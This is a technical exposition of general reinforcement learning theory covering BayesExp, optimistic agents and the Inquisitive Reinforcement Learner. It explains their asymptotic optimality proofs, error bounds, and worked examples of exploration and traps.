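BayesExp comes from Lattimore's 2013 doctoral thesis, *Theory of general reinforcement learning*. The designer chooses positive thresholds $\varepsilon_t$ that decrease to zero. At step $t$, the agent calculates $V^{*}_{\mathrm{IG}}(h_{<t})$, the most information it can expect to gain over the next $H_t(\varepsilon_t)$ steps.

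- If this is more than $\varepsilon_t$, the agent follows the most informative policy for all $H_t(\varepsilon_t)$ steps.
- Otherwise, it follows the Bayes-optimal policy for one step and then repeats the test.

The threshold determines both how much information justifies exploring and how long each exploration phase lasts. Lowering it makes the agent more thorough but lengthens each phase.

When the agent exploits, it already knows enough to do well. Let $\eta$ be $\varepsilon_t$ plus the largest total variation distance between the forecasts of $\mu$ and $\xi$ over the horizon under any policy. Then

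$$V^{*}_{\mu} \;\le\; V^{\pi^{*}_{\mu}}_{\xi} + \eta \;\le\; V^{\pi^{*}_{\xi}}_{\xi} + \eta \;\le\; V^{\pi^{*}_{\xi}}_{\mu} + 2\eta .$$

The outer inequalities require accurate forecasts under both the optimal policy $\pi^{*}_{\mu}$ and the Bayes-optimal policy $\pi^{*}_{\xi}$. On-policy learning alone could not guarantee accuracy under $\pi^{*}_{\mu}$, since the agent may never have followed that policy. The information-gain test guarantees accuracy under both policies. If $\mu$ has posterior weight 0.5 and the threshold is 0.01, $\eta$ is at most 0.094, so the Bayes-optimal policy has a gap of at most 0.19. This bound goes to zero as the threshold does.

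### The exploration budget

The agent can't explore too often, because the information available is limited and each exploration phase is expected to gain some of it. Let the phases start at steps $t_1, t_2, \dots$ and assume again that the prior has finite entropy. The sum $C$ of the expected gains at these steps is then finite with probability 1, by the argument for the information-seeking agent. Each expected gain exceeds the threshold at that time, so $\varepsilon_{t_1} + \varepsilon_{t_2} + \dots \le C$.

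A phase that starts at step $t$ lasts $H_t(\varepsilon_t)$ steps, which is $H_t(\varepsilon_t)/\varepsilon_t$ times its threshold. All phases that start by step $T$ therefore take at most

$$C \cdot \max_{t \le T} \frac{H_t(\varepsilon_t)}{\varepsilon_t}$$

steps in total. If $H_t(\varepsilon_t)/\varepsilon_t$ grows more slowly than $t$, the share of time that the agent spends exploring goes to zero.

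For a class of 1,024 environments with equal prior weights, the initial entropy is 10 bits. The table shows the resulting bound on the share of time spent exploring, averaged over the environments, for $\varepsilon_t = t^{-1/4}$.

| Steps so far | Threshold | Geometric, $\gamma = 0.95$ | Subgeometric |
|---|---|---|---|
| One million | 0.032 bits | 2.2% | no useful bound |
| One billion | 0.0056 bits | 0.018% | 58% |
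| One trillion | 0.001 bits | 0.00014% | 14% |

These are upper limits. An agent that learns everything early stops exploring sooner. The subgeometric bound shrinks slowly because a single phase at step one billion lasts about 328,000 steps.

### The theorem

Lattimore's theorem states that BayesExp is weakly asymptotically optimal in a countable class of stochastic environments if

$$\frac{H_t(\varepsilon_t)}{\varepsilon_t} = o(t),$$

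that is, if the ratio grows more slowly than $t$. The thresholds must go to zero, but not too fast. Under geometric discounting, $\varepsilon_t = t^{-1/2}$ is slow enough. Under the subgeometric discount the same thresholds give a ratio of order $t \ln t$, which violates the condition, but $t^{-1/4}$ satisfies it.

The gap of the Bayes-optimal policy goes to zero at exploitation steps, and exploration takes up a vanishing share of time. But shortly before an exploration phase, the value of BayesExp can be lower than that of the Bayes-optimal policy, because it accounts for the rewards BayesExp will give up by exploring. The proof must therefore also show that steps at which such a phase is likely to begin within the horizon become rare.

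Suitable thresholds exist whenever $H_t(\varepsilon)$ grows more slowly than $t$ for every fixed $\varepsilon$, because the designer can let $\varepsilon_t$ fall as slowly as necessary. Under the quadratic discount no thresholds work, since even one phase with a threshold of 1/2 lasts as long as the agent has already run. BayesExp is deterministic, and no deterministic policy can be weakly optimal in all computable environments if the horizon grows in proportion to $t$. BayesExp therefore succeeds in that class for every discount function that allows any deterministic agent to succeed.

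A deterministic agent that is weakly optimal in all computable environments must be incomputable. Leike shows that a weakly optimal agent can still be limit computable, which means that a program can keep revising its guess about the agent's next action until the guess stops changing.

### Why the guarantee is only weak

Bursts of exploration can continue forever, although they become rare. In the class used to show that Thompson sampling is not strongly optimal, the agent can leave home, where the reward is 1/2, to test whether a better path has opened. Suppose the prior weights are the same as in the numerical example for that class, and the path never opens.

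Suppose the agent tries the path at step 10 and finds it closed. The probability that the path opens later is now about 0.001, and finding out would yield only about 0.011 bits. The agent next explores when the threshold $\varepsilon_t$ falls below this amount, which happens around step 8,000 with $\varepsilon_t = t^{-1/2}$ but not until around step 64 million with $\varepsilon_t = t^{-1/4}$. A Thompson sampling agent waits about 7,000 steps on average. A Bayes-optimal agent with a fixed horizon never tries again, because 0.011 bits of information cannot make up for the lost reward.

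During each of these phases, the BayesExp agent ignores reward for the whole horizon. Once it finds the path closed, it has nothing left to learn in that phase, so it has no reason to go home and collect the reward of 1/2. Its gap can therefore be almost 1/2 at the start of infinitely many phases.

If the discount function is computable, BayesExp cannot be strongly optimal in the class of all deterministic computable environments, because it is deterministic and no deterministic policy is strongly optimal there. It cannot be optimal in mean there either, since the two notions coincide when both the policy and the environment are deterministic. Thompson sampling with a constant tolerance, however, is optimal in mean.

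In a recoverable environment, weak optimality implies sublinear regret under the discount conditions given earlier. BayesExp therefore has sublinear regret in every finite communicating MDP in its class under the subgeometric discount, if the thresholds satisfy Lattimore's condition.

### Exploring only what might pay

BayesExp investigates anything it can learn about, even if the knowledge could never increase its reward. Suppose an archive has 1,000 pages, each showing an unknown bit, and the agent knows that reading them never brings any reward. If all combinations of bits are equally likely, the archive holds 1,000 bits of information. Once the threshold is low enough, BayesExp reads every page. A Thompson sampling agent never enters the archive, because doing so isn't optimal in any environment.

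The same curiosity helps in the earlier class of 1,000 bandits, where Thompson sampling neglects the extra arm that shows which arm is best. Pulling that arm once yields about 10 bits, whereas testing one of the other arms yields about 0.011 bits. An information-seeking policy pulls the extra arm as part of its first plan, and BayesExp never needs to explore after that.

*Bayesian Reinforcement Learning with Exploration* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2014) presents a later algorithm, also called BayesExp, for finite classes of $K$ environments and geometric discounting. This version explores only with policies that might be useful. At each decision, the agent considers the Bayes-optimal policy and the optimal policy for each environment that is still plausible. If some plausible environment and the mixture give sufficiently different predictions for one of these policies, the agent spends a full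 horizon following the policy with the largest difference. Otherwise, it follows the Bayes-optimal policy for one step.

The algorithm measures disagreement by total variation distance instead of information gain. Each environment has a counter, to which the agent adds the squared distance between that environment's forecast and the mixture's. When the counter exceeds a fixed limit, the agent discards the environment. Each exploration phase adds at least a fixed amount to some counter, so the number of phases is bounded on every possible history. The agent keeps the true environment with high probability, because that environment's forecasts cannot keep differing from the mixture's on data it generates.

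This gives a finite bound where the countable case has only a limit. On the scale from 0 to 1 used here, Lattimore and Hutter prove that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the value gap exceeds $\varepsilon$ at no more than

$$\frac{416\,K d}{\varepsilon^2}\,\ln\frac{4K}{\delta^2} \quad \text{steps, where } d = \frac{\ln(12/\varepsilon)}{\ln(1/\gamma)} .$$

For ten environments, $\gamma = 0.95$, $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and $\delta = 0.05$, this is about 380 million steps. Lattimore and Hutter show that, up to constants, no algorithm can improve the bound by more than a logarithmic factor in every class of $K$ environments. In their hardest class, the better of two actions changes at a different time in each environment, so the agent has to test again whenever a change might have occurred.

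The algorithm needs far fewer steps on easier classes. Suppose a class contains ten bandits with ten arms each, where the best arm gives a reward with probability 0.5, the others give one with probability 0.3, and the agent cares only about the next reward. For the same $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$, the general bound would be about 4 million steps, but a separate analysis of this case gives about 7,500. The algorithm needs no information about how easy the class is, because larger differences between the forecasts fill the counters faster.

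### Exposure to traps

Orseau and colleagues report that the information-seeking agent avoids actions that lead to inescapable traps. For this agent, a trap is a place where it can learn nothing more. A room that gives a reward of 1 at every step forever is therefore a trap if nothing in it is unknown. The agent is attracted to a room full of surprises even if the room gives no reward.

This caution extends only to the end of the agent's plan. Suppose a machine gives a reward of 0.9 per step, and pressing a button destroys it permanently, so that the reward is 0 at every later step. The agent knows this, but it doesn't know whether the smoke from the destroyed machine will be black or white, and considers both equally likely. An information-seeking agent with much else to learn would leave the button for later, since pressing it would end all further information from the machine. But BayesExp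 counts only the information gained before the current phase ends, so it can learn the rest first and press the button at the last step of the phase.

If the colour of the smoke is the only unknown, pressing the button gives exactly one bit of information. With $\varepsilon_t = t^{-1/4}$ and $\gamma = 0.95$, BayesExp starts exploring at step 2 and has destroyed the machine by the end of step 5. It is still weakly asymptotically optimal, because no policy can earn any reward afterwards, so the value gap is zero.

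Neither a Bayes-optimal agent nor a Thompson sampling agent ever presses the button, because pressing it is not optimal in either environment. The 2014 version of BayesExp doesn't press it either, since none of the policies it considers for exploration would. These agents can still enter a trap that they mistake for an opportunity. In heaven and hell, for example, no method of exploration makes the first choice safe.

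## Optimistic agents

An optimistic agent acts as if it were in the most favourable environment that the evidence still allows, so it needs no random draws or separate exploration phases. If it receives everything it expected, it is doing as well as it could in any environment remaining in its class. Otherwise, its observations contradict the assumed environment, and it removes that environment from the class. Sunehag and Hutter (2012), in *Optimistic Agents are Asymptotically Optimal*, extended this principle from MDPs to environments of any kind.

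### Finite classes of deterministic environments

The basic algorithm assumes a finite class of deterministic environments that contains the true one.

1. Among all environments consistent with the history, and all policies, choose the pair $(\nu^*, \pi^*)$ with the highest value.
2. Follow $\pi^*$. After each percept, remove every environment that would have produced a different percept.
3. If $\nu^*$ is among those removed, return to step 1.

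Sunehag and Hutter prove that the value gap of this agent is exactly zero from some step $T$ onwards, so the agent is strongly asymptotically optimal.

The proof first shows that $\nu^*$ remains the most favourable environment for as long as it is consistent with the history. Suppose that a rival environment had a higher optimal value at some later history. Both environments are consistent with that history, so their rewards are the same up to that point. When the agent chose $\nu^*$, a policy that copied the agent's actions until then and acted optimally for the rival afterwards would already have had a higher value in the rival than the optimal value in $\nu^*$, so the agent would have chosen the rival instead.

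A finite class allows only finitely many removals, and the agent never removes the true environment $\mu$. After the last removal, $\nu^*$ and $\mu$ produce the same percepts for ever under the agent's policy $\pi$, so

$$V^{\pi}_{\mu} = V^{\pi}_{\nu^*} = V^{*}_{\nu^*} \ge V^{*}_{\mu} .$$

The agent knows only that no remaining candidate environment offers more reward than it is already getting, and it may never find out which environment it is in.

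The published proof uses geometric discounting, but this argument works for any discount function with fixed weights for each time step. The argument does not contradict Lattimore and Hutter's 2011 theorem that no deterministic policy is strongly optimal in all deterministic computable environments, because that class of environments is infinite.

### The bound on suboptimal steps

The agent can have a large value gap only shortly before a removal. If $\nu^*$ predicts the next $\ell$ percepts correctly, the agent receives the predicted rewards for $\ell$ steps, and only the discount weight after those steps can cause a loss. Each removal therefore accounts for at most one effective horizon of bad steps. Sunehag and Hutter (2015), in *Rationality, Optimism and Guarantees in General Reinforcement Learning*, state that the gap exceeds $\varepsilon$ at no more than

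$$(|\mathcal{M}|-1)\,\frac{-\ln\bigl(\varepsilon(1-\gamma)\bigr)}{1-\gamma}$$

steps, where $|\mathcal{M}|$ is the number of environments. Their values are not divided by the remaining weight and can be as large as $1/(1-\gamma)$. On the scale from 0 to 1, $\varepsilon(1-\gamma)$ becomes simply $\varepsilon$.

For ten environments, $\gamma = 0.95$ and a gap of 0.1 on that scale, the bound is $9 \times \ln 10 / 0.05 \approx 414$ steps. The 2012 paper used the factor $|\mathcal{M}|$ instead of $|\mathcal{M}|-1$, which gives 460. For a gap of 0.01, the bound only doubles, to 829. The corresponding bound for the 2014 version of BayesExp is about 380 million steps, but that agent must also handle stochastic environments.

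A class of ten environments can come fairly close to the bound. Suppose there are ten buttons, and in environment $\nu_i$ an agent that presses button $i$ for 30 steps in a row receives a reward of 1 at the 30th press and at every step after that. An eleventh action gives a reward of 0.1 in every environment, and all other rewards are 0. With $\gamma = 0.95$, pressing the right button from the start has a value of $0.95^{29} \approx 0.226$. The optimist presses button 1 for 30 steps, removes $\nu_1$, then does the same with button 2, and so on. If $\nu_{10}$ is the true environment, the agent spends 270 steps on the wrong buttons, and at 259 of these its gap exceeds 0.1.

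A Bayes-optimal agent with equal prior weights always takes the eleventh action, because it values testing one button and then giving up at only about 0.04, and testing several in turn at no more than 0.1. Its gap is therefore 0.126 at every step.

The bound limits the number of bad steps but not when they occur. If two environments first differ at step one million, the agent may make its mistakes around then. Under a growing horizon, the number of bad steps also depends on when the agent removes environments. With the subgeometric discount, about 4,600 steps with a gap above 0.1 can precede a removal at step one million.

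### Counting laws instead of environments

In the button example, each failure rules out only one environment. Lattimore, Hutter and Sunehag studied such worst cases in *The Sample-Complexity of General Reinforcement Learning* (2013). Sunehag and Hutter cite that paper for the claim that, in general, no bound can grow more slowly than linearly with the number of environments. But many classes have more structure, so one observation can rule out a large part of the class.

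Sunehag and Hutter describe environments by laws. A percept consists of several features, one of which is the reward. A deterministic law predicts some of these features for some histories and actions, and makes no prediction otherwise. A set of laws defines an environment if at least one law predicts each feature for every history and action, and no two laws ever make conflicting predictions. The environment class consists of all environments that such sets define.

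Suppose an agent faces 20 levers, each of which either always gives a reward of 1 or always gives 0. There are $2^{20}$, or about a million, possible environments, but 40 laws are enough to describe them, two for each lever. One law predicts a reward of 1 when the agent pulls the lever, and the other predicts 0. If the agent pulls an untried lever and receives 0, it can discard the law that predicted 1, which rules out half of the remaining environments.

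Each time the assumed environment fails, at least one of its laws fails, and the laws of the true environment never fail. If $\mathcal{T}$ is the set of laws and $l$ is the smallest number of laws that define a complete environment, then $|\mathcal{T}|-l$ can therefore replace the factor $|\mathcal{M}|-1$ in the bound. For the levers, this factor is 20 instead of 1,048,575. With $\gamma = 0.95$ and a gap of 0.1, the bound falls from about 48 million steps to about 920.

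The agent behaves the same whether we count laws or environments, because the environments that the surviving laws define are exactly those consistent with the history. Using laws improves the analysis and may let the agent avoid storing a million environments.

Factored MDPs use a similar idea. *Near-optimal Reinforcement Learning in Factored MDPs* (2014) gives the example of a production line in which each machine's next state depends only on its own state and those of its neighbours. If ten machines have five states each, the line has almost ten million joint states, but for each action the agent has only about a thousand local situations to learn. In a companion paper on localisation and factorisation, Sunehag and Hutter (2015) extend their bounds from deterministic to stochastic laws.

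### Stochastic environments and the likelihood threshold

In a stochastic class, a wrong environment may never assign probability zero to what the agent sees. The agent therefore removes an environment when its likelihood, meaning the probability it gives to the percepts so far, is too low in comparison with the best remaining one. The designer chooses a threshold $z$ between 0 and 1, and the agent removes $\nu$ when

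$$\frac{\nu(h)}{\max_{\tilde\nu}\tilde\nu(h)} \le z .$$

An environment can now become less favourable without being removed, so the agent chooses the most favourable one afresh at every step.

Sunehag and Hutter prove that, under geometric discounting, the value gap goes to zero with probability at least $1 - z(|\mathcal{M}|-1)$ for any finite class $\mathcal{M}$ of stochastic environments that contains the true one. For ten environments and $z = 0.001$, this probability is at least 0.991. The theorem allows any $z$ below 1, but with ten environments the lower bound falls to zero when $z$ reaches $1/9$ and is negative for larger $z$.

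The guarantee is probabilistic because the agent may remove the true environment $\mu$. For any other environment $\nu$, the ratio $\nu(h)/\mu(h)$ starts at 1 and is a martingale when $\mu$ generates the percepts. By Doob's inequality, the probability that this ratio ever reaches $1/z$ is at most $z$. There are $|\mathcal{M}|-1$ other environments, so the probability of removing $\mu$ is at most $z(|\mathcal{M}|-1)$.

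If the true environment survives, the rest of the proof resembles the deterministic case:

1. With probability 1, each ratio $\nu(h)/\mu(h)$ either goes to zero or stays away from it. In the first case the agent eventually removes $\nu$. In the second, the forecasts of $\nu$ and $\mu$ under the agent's own policy converge, by a generalisation of the Blackwell–Dubins theorem. All environments that remain for ever therefore come to agree on the value of the agent's policy.
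2. Now imagine an environment that behaves, at each history, like the one the agent considers most favourable there. Switching from one favourable environment to a still more favourable one can only increase the value. In this combined environment, the agent's policy is therefore worth at least as much as the optimal policy is in $\mu$.
3. The combined environment consists of parts that all predict nearly what $\mu$ predicts under the agent's policy. The agent's value in $\mu$ is therefore almost as high.

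In the earlier example of a safe and a risky action, the optimistic agent starts with the risky one because $\nu_1$ is more favourable. Let $z = 0.01$. If $\nu_2$ is true, the agent typically removes $\nu_1$ after about five attempts and takes the safe action from then on. But if the first five attempts all succeed, which happens with probability $0.3^5 \approx 0.0024$, it removes $\nu_2$ instead. Removal is final, so the agent takes the risky action forever and earns 0.3 per step on average instead of the safe action's 0.6.

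This guarantee is weaker than strong asymptotic optimality, which requires probability 1, and it does not imply optimality in mean. The expected gap in the limit is at most $z(|\mathcal{M}|-1)$. A smaller $z$ lowers this bound, but the agent then needs more evidence to reject an overly optimistic hypothesis.

The theorem has no bound on the number of mistakes. In 2015 Sunehag and Hutter obtained one for an agent that cares only about the next reward. It compares the most optimistic and the most pessimistic prediction for the action it is about to take. If they differ by more than $\varepsilon/4$, at least one of them must be noticeably wrong, and the agent keeps a running account of the errors of both environments. It removes an environment when its errors add up to more than chance would explain. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the number of steps with a gap above $\varepsilon$ is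 then of the order

$$\frac{|\mathcal{M}|}{\varepsilon^2}\,\log^2\frac{1}{\delta},$$

up to further logarithmic factors. They conjecture a similar result for longer horizons.

### When a Bayesian mixture is itself optimistic

Sunehag and Hutter prove that a Bayes-optimal agent's value gap also goes to zero with probability 1 if the agent is optimistic, meaning that from some step onwards the optimal value in its mixture $\xi$ is at least as high as in the true environment $\mu$. This holds because the agent's estimate of its own value is $V^{*}_{\xi}$, which is at least $V^{*}_{\mu}$, and on-policy value convergence makes that estimate correct in the limit.

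Their example is a line of six positions. The first gives a reward of 0 and the next four give $-1$. The last gives $+1$ in one environment and $-1$ in the other. With $\gamma = 0.9$ and equal prior weights, walking to the end to check is worth about $-0.15$, so a Bayes-optimal agent stays at the first position, even though the walk is worth 0.31 in the good environment. If the designer adds a third environment with a very large reward at the end, the mixture becomes optimistic and the agent walks to the end.

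An agent can also use several mixtures and follow whichever is currently most favourable. Each mixture must give every event at least a fixed fraction of its true probability, but only one has to be optimistic at any given time.

Sunehag and Hutter defend such behaviour with axioms about bets. A classically rational agent that accepts one side of a bet must be willing to reject the other. Under their weaker axioms, an agent must accept the other side of any bet it rejects, but it may find both sides acceptable. It then acts as if it had a set of probability distributions and accepted every bet that looks good under at least one of them. This makes sense for a learner that sees the outcomes of only the bets it accepts.

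### Compact classes

Many natural classes are infinite because they have continuous parameters, such as the transition probabilities of an MDP. Roughly, a class is compact if, for any accuracy, finitely many of its members can approximate all of it to that accuracy. For a fixed accuracy, Sunehag and Hutter propose covering the class with finitely many small balls and running the finite algorithm on their centres.

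Whether a class of environments is compact depends on how distance is defined. The 2012 paper used the total variation distance over the whole future and gave the MDPs with a fixed number of states as an example of a compact class. Under that distance, coins that land heads with probability 0.50 and 0.51 are as far apart as possible, because their long-run frequencies distinguish them with certainty. The example therefore fails under a literal reading of the definition. The 2015 paper also allows a distance based on value, the largest difference between the values of any policy in the two environments after any history. This distance avoids the problem under geometric discounting.

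However, the likelihood test may remove a centre that is close to the truth but not equal to it. Suppose that at every step the agent observes a fair coin toss that has no effect on reward. One arm always gives a reward of 0.5, and a second gives 0 until step 1,000 and 1 afterwards. The first centre predicts the rewards correctly, so its value distance from the truth is zero, but it assumes heads with probability 0.6. The second centre has the correct coin probability but assumes that the second arm never improves. With $z = 0.01$, the agent removes the first centre after about 230 steps, and from step 1,000 onwards it loses 0.5 reward per step. A test that compares predicted rewards and tolerates small errors would keep the first centre.

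Sunehag and Hutter add a confidence radius that shrinks to zero over time, so that the agent can eventually reach any given accuracy. The agent considers all environments within this radius of one that has passed the likelihood test. The value gap goes to zero with probability at least $p$ if the class is compact, the likelihood ratios converge for all its members at once, and the true environment stays within the radius at all times with probability $p$. The theorem assumes a suitable radius, which has to be constructed for each particular class.

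### Countable classes

With infinitely many environments, there may always be another one in which a high reward is just out of reach, and the agent could pursue such rewards forever. In 2015 Sunehag and Hutter therefore let the agent start with a finite class and add environments from a list. The agent adds an environment only when the number of steps at which its current candidates disagreed about the chosen action is below a budget $N(t)$, which grows without limit.

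The result covers deterministic environments and an agent that cares only about the next reward. Such an agent is weakly asymptotically optimal if it never introduces more than $N(t)$ environments by step $t$ and $N(t)/t$ goes to zero. For longer horizons, each new environment can cause about two further horizons' worth of mistakes.

A faster-growing budget lets the agent consider the true environment sooner but allows more mistakes. Suppose the true environment is number 500 on the list. With $N(t) = \sqrt{t}$, the agent cannot consider it before step 250,000, but from then until step one million, disagreements account for at most 1,000 mistakes. With $N(t) = t^{0.9}$, the agent can consider it from about step 1,000, but the bound on later mistakes from disagreements rises to about 250,000. The agent cannot stop adding environments once it has added the true one, because it does not know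 which one is true.

Sunehag and Hutter prove a weaker result for stochastic countable classes. If every environment in the class assigns positive probability to every event that can actually happen, and some environment is always optimistic, the agent eventually considers each environment on the list, and from some point on it makes mistakes only while its candidates disagree. But adding a new environment can start a disagreement of unknown length, so the share of time spent on mistakes need not go to zero. They left weak optimality for these classes to future work.

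### Optimism in bandits and MDPs

Optimism had long been a standard method for bandits and MDPs. A typical bandit algorithm keeps a confidence interval for the mean reward of each arm and pulls the arm with the highest upper end. If the intervals are $[0, 0.3]$, $[0.7, 0.8]$ and $[0.2, 0.85]$, it pulls the third arm. An agent that maximises expected reward and considers all values in an interval equally likely would pull the second. An optimist would never pull the first, because its best case is worse than the second arm's worst case, but an agent that explores purely to reduce uncertainty might. Sunehag and Hutter call such exploration irrational and count BayesExp among the agents that engage in it. For MDPs, the algorithms MBIE and UCRL keep a confidence interval for each transition probability and follow the best policy for the most favourable MDP within these intervals. Their guarantees,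 including the regret bounds treated in a later section, depend on the number of states and not on the number of possible MDPs, because each visit to a state provides evidence about all MDPs. The general theory cannot rely on repeated visits, so its guarantees depend on the number of environments or laws.

### The optimist near a trap

All these results compare the agent with the best policy from the history it has reached. Suppose a machine with a lever gives a reward of 0.8 per step if the agent leaves it alone. In $\nu_1$, pulling the lever raises the reward to 1 for ever. In $\nu_2$, pulling it destroys the machine, and every later reward is 0. The optimistic agent pulls the lever at its first step because $\nu_1$ is the more favourable environment.

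If $\nu_2$ is the true environment, the agent receives 0 and removes $\nu_1$. Its gap is 0.8 before the pull and zero afterwards. With $\gamma = 0.95$, the error bound for two environments allows up to 46 steps with a gap above 0.1, and the agent has had only one. Its regret still grows by 0.8 with each step, reaching 800 after 1,000 steps.

The optimistic agent is certain to pull the lever, even if the designer considers $\nu_1$ a one-in-a-million possibility, because the algorithm has no prior weights. It would also pull the lever if the reward were 0.81 instead of 1. With equal prior weights, a Bayes-optimal agent does not pull the lever, because the expected value of doing so is only 0.5, and a Thompson sampling agent pulls it at the first step with probability 1/2.

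If the lever in $\nu_2$ only stops the machine for 100 steps, the agent loses 80 units of reward once from the same mistake, and its regret stays at 80. This environment is recoverable under the subgeometric discount, and the theorem of Leike and colleagues implies that the deterministic optimist has sublinear regret in every recoverable environment in its class.

Sunehag and Hutter acknowledge that a low error count alone is therefore a poor goal. As a partial remedy, they suggest an agent that is pessimistic first, ruling out every action that would lead to disaster in some environment of its class, and then optimistic about the remaining actions. In the lever example, this agent settles for 0.8 per step. If $\nu_1$ is the true environment, it loses 0.2 per step forever, and the error bound no longer includes this loss because it covers only what is possible without the forbidden action.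 In the heaven and hell example, the agent would rule out both actions and then have to consider both again. The same happens in any class large enough that every action is disastrous in at least one of its environments.

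## Strongly asymptotically optimal agents and gridworld comparisons

Thompson sampling and BayesExp both commit to exploring for many steps at a time, so they have large value gaps infinitely often in some environments. In 2016 Leike and colleagues left open whether any policy could avoid this and be strongly asymptotically optimal in a general class of stochastic environments. The 2011 theorem had ruled out only deterministic policies. In 2019 Cohen and colleagues showed that a randomized policy, the Inquisitive Reinforcement Learner (Inq), is strongly asymptotically optimal in the class of all computable environments, provided that the agent's horizon is bounded. Inq decides at every step whether to explore, and explores less as it has less left to learn.

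### How Inq explores

At each step, Inq takes either the Bayes-optimal action or the next action of an expedition. An $m$-step expedition is the plan with the highest expected information gain over $m$ steps. Let $I_m(h)$ be the information that the agent expects from the best $m$-step expedition starting at history $h$. At step $t$, the probability that Inq acts on the $m$-step expedition that began $k$ steps earlier is

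$$\rho(h_{<t}, m, k) = \min\left\{ \frac{1}{m^2(m+1)},\; \eta\, I_m(h_{<t-k}) \right\}, \qquad 0 \le k < m,$$

where the designer chooses the constant $\eta > 0$. The total exploration probability $\beta$ is the sum of these probabilities over all $m$ and $k$. There are at most $m$ values of $k$ for each $m$, so expeditions of length $m$ have a total probability of at most $1/(m(m+1))$. These limits add up to exactly 1 over all lengths.

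| Length $m$ of the expedition | Highest probability of following it at one step | Highest probability of choosing it $m$ times in a row |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 2 | 1/12 | 1/144 |
| 3 | 1/36 | 1/46,656 |
| 6 | 1/252 | $4 \times 10^{-15}$ |
| 10 | 1/1,100 | $4 \times 10^{-31}$ |

Inq needs expeditions of every length because it can discover some facts only after many steps. It also considers expeditions already under way, because constant replanning could postpone an experiment forever, as with the information-seeking agent. This gives it some chance of completing each expedition.

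However, Inq never commits to completing an expedition. Cohen and colleagues point out that if the agent always had to complete long expeditions, its value would drop sharply infinitely often. An Inq agent in the middle of an expedition will probably return to the Bayes-optimal policy at the next step, so its value stays high even then.

The earlier agent can flip a fair coin or pull a lever, and pulling the lever gives 0.47 bits of information and settles which environment it is in. Suppose only the coin gives reward and $\eta = 1$. At the first step, the one-step expedition has probability 0.47. If the agent pulls the lever at that step, it has nothing left to learn, but longer expeditions that began at the first step keep their probabilities until they end. At step 100 their total probability is about 0.00005. Over the agent's lifetime, these expeditions take up about a third of a step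 on average.

Long expeditions are extremely rare. In the earlier class with a 45-step path, suppose the agent gives all environments with an open path a total weight below 0.002, so that the Bayes-optimal action is always to leave the path. When $r$ steps remain, only expeditions of at least $r$ steps can reveal anything, and their total probability is at most $1/r$. The chance of completing the path from a given starting step is therefore at most $1/45!$, about $8 \times 10^{-57}$. But if the path is open, Inq still completes it eventually with probability 1.

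### Why the value gap vanishes

Cohen and colleagues prove that Inq's value gap goes to zero with probability 1 if the true environment $\mu$ is in the class and the horizon is bounded. A horizon is bounded if, for every $\varepsilon > 0$, there is a fixed $m$ such that the next $m$ steps at any time $t$ carry all but a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the remaining discount weight. Geometric discounting has this property. The proof also requires a prior with finite entropy, which they obtain by making an environment's prior weight fall slightly faster with its complexity than it does in AIXI.

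1. **The probability of each expedition goes to zero.** From any step, the agent completes the best $m$-step expedition with probability at least $\rho^m$, where $\rho$ is that expedition's probability at each step. The expected information gain over those $m$ steps is therefore at least $\rho^m I_m$, and $I_m$ is at least $\rho/\eta$. Expeditions that start $m$ steps apart do not overlap, and under the mixture the total expected information is at most the prior entropy $\mathrm{Ent}(w)$. Adding up the $m$ possible offsets gives

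$$\mathbb{E}_{\mu}\left[\sum_{t} \rho(h_{<t}, m, 0)^{m+1}\right] \le \frac{m\,\eta\,\mathrm{Ent}(w)}{w(\mu)} .$$

A sum with a finite expectation is finite with probability 1, so its terms go to zero.

2. **The total exploration probability $\beta$ goes to zero.** Expeditions of at least $M$ steps contribute at most $1/M$, however much there is to learn. For any fixed $M$ there are finitely many shorter ones, and each of their probabilities goes to zero.

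3. **Forecasts become accurate under every policy.** For a fixed $m$, the cap $1/(m^2(m+1))$ does not change, so $\rho$ can go to zero only if $I_m$ does. By the inequality used earlier for the information-seeking agent, the forecasts of the mixture $\xi$ and the true environment must then nearly agree for every $m$-step plan.

4. **Inq acts almost optimally.** Choose $m$ so that the steps after the next $m$ carry at most a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the weight. By step 3, the Bayes-optimal policy is then nearly optimal in $\mu$. By step 2, Inq is likely to follow that policy for all of the next $m$ steps. Its value is therefore close to the optimal value.

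Step 4 requires a small correction to the published proof. The proof uses the fact that $\beta$ goes to zero along the actual history, but the agent's value depends on all the histories that might follow. Since $\beta$ never exceeds 1, the conditional expectation of the largest future $\beta$ also goes to zero with probability 1. This bounds the chance of exploring during the next $m$ steps.

The proof gives no useful rate. For 1,024 environments with equal prior weights (an entropy of 10 bits) and $\eta = 1$, the first inequality allows the six-step expedition to stay at its maximum probability for an average of up to $60 \times 252^7$, or about $4 \times 10^{18}$, steps across the environments.

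Inq is also incomputable for the class of all computable environments. Cohen and colleagues note that the argument against deterministic computable policies extends to random ones. For example, an environment can approximately calculate the policy's action probabilities and give reward 1 only for the less likely of two actions. The policy then averages little more than 1/2 per step, although 1 is always available. This environment also shows that programs with access to random numbers can't be weakly optimal, a question Lattimore and Hutter had left open. A program can run Inq for a finite class of computable environments.

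### Where the proof needs a bounded horizon

The first three steps of the proof hold for any discount function. Step 4 needs one number $m$ that works at every late time, both for the forecasts and for the chance that Inq follows the Bayes-optimal policy throughout.

If the horizon grows, the forecasts must become accurate over ever longer periods. Suppose the forecast error over the next $k$ steps at time $t$ were $k/(k+t)$. For every fixed $k$, the error would go to zero as $t$ grows, but for $k = t$ it would always be 1/2. Cohen and colleagues therefore doubt that Inq is strongly optimal with an unbounded horizon. They also tentatively suspect that no agent with an unbounded horizon can be strongly optimal in all computable environments.

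A long walk without reward is not enough to prove their suspicion, as the following example, which is not from the literature, shows. Under the quadratic discount, home gives reward 1/2, and a path may open at an unknown time. To test the path, the agent must walk without reward for half its current age, but it can turn back at any step and be home at once. Suppose it sets out at each step $2^n$ with $n \ge 2$, and turns back with probability $1/(\delta_n 2^n)$ per step, where $\delta_n = 1/(2\ln n)$. At every step, the rest of the walk then carries at most about $\delta_n$ of the remaining discount weight in expectation, so the gap to the optimal value goes to zero while the path is closed. The agent completes each walk with probability about $1/n$, and these probabilities sum to infinity, so with probability 1 it eventually discovers an open path. It is therefore strongly optimal in this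 class. The question is still open for the class of all computable environments.

### Bounded horizons and recoverability

By the regret theorem, Inq with geometric discounting has sublinear regret in every recoverable environment of its class. But the bounded horizon of geometric discounting makes recoverability much harder to satisfy.

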